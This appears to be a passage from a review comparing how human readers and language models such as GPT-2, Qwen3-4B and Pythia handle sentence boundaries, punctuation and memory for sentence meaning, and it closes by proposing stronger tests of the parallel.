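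People can find boundaries without punctuation, however, as they do whenever they listen to speech. He and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 50 people marked boundaries while they listened to 97 short recordings, with transcripts that contained no sentence punctuation. Grammar and intonation guided their choices, but so did the demands of each word:

| One standard deviation more of | Change in the odds of marking a boundary |
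|---|---|
| Memory cost after the word | −31% |
| Integration cost | +9% |
| Semantic mismatch | +16% |

Listeners therefore tended to mark a boundary where the last word had completed some links and few were still open. Intonation and pauses may give listeners much of the information that punctuation gives readers.

Models don't depend completely on punctuation either. Skrill and Norman-Haignere found that GPT-2's later layers adjusted to sentence boundaries in text without punctuation. So both people and models use punctuation when it is present and can partly do without it. Models may still rely on it more than people do, but Liu and Ding made the only direct comparison, and they never removed the punctuation for their human participants. Those participants also read Chinese, in which the wrap-up effect seems to be absent or reversed.

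### Similar behaviour and similar mechanisms

A reader can spend longer on a difficult word, but a transformer applies the same layers to every token, so a change in its vectors is a different kind of evidence from a longer reading time. The vectors in Qwen3-4B change at the end of a sentence, which is also where readers do extra work, so He and colleagues call the changes a possible counterpart of that work.

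The text alone could produce this agreement. Semantic mismatch also peaks at the last word, and it is calculated only from a table of word vectors, without a reader or any sentence processing. If writers tend to put new information at the end of a sentence, any system that responds to new information will behave differently there.

People forget the wording of a sentence but keep its meaning. Someone who remembers the meaning of "The captain helped the baker" knows who helped whom. The LSTM kept the categories of the nouns but not their order, which isn't enough to recover that information. The models that Tarasov and colleagues limited to one gist token per sentence are a closer match to human memory, but they lost specific items because the researchers blocked access to the earlier words, whereas people forget wording without any such restriction.

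*Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale* (2024) examines whether Pythia models retrieve concrete nouns better than abstract ones, as people do in some memory tests. A model could show this advantage because of how writers use concrete words, even if it stores them quite differently from a person.

He and colleagues analysed reading times and the model's vectors separately, so they didn't test whether the two vary together across sentences. The case for a connection would be stronger if the sentences that slow readers most at the end also produced the largest changes in the model's vectors, after accounting for word length, frequency and surprisal. An interchange intervention at the period could then show which later predictions those changes affect.
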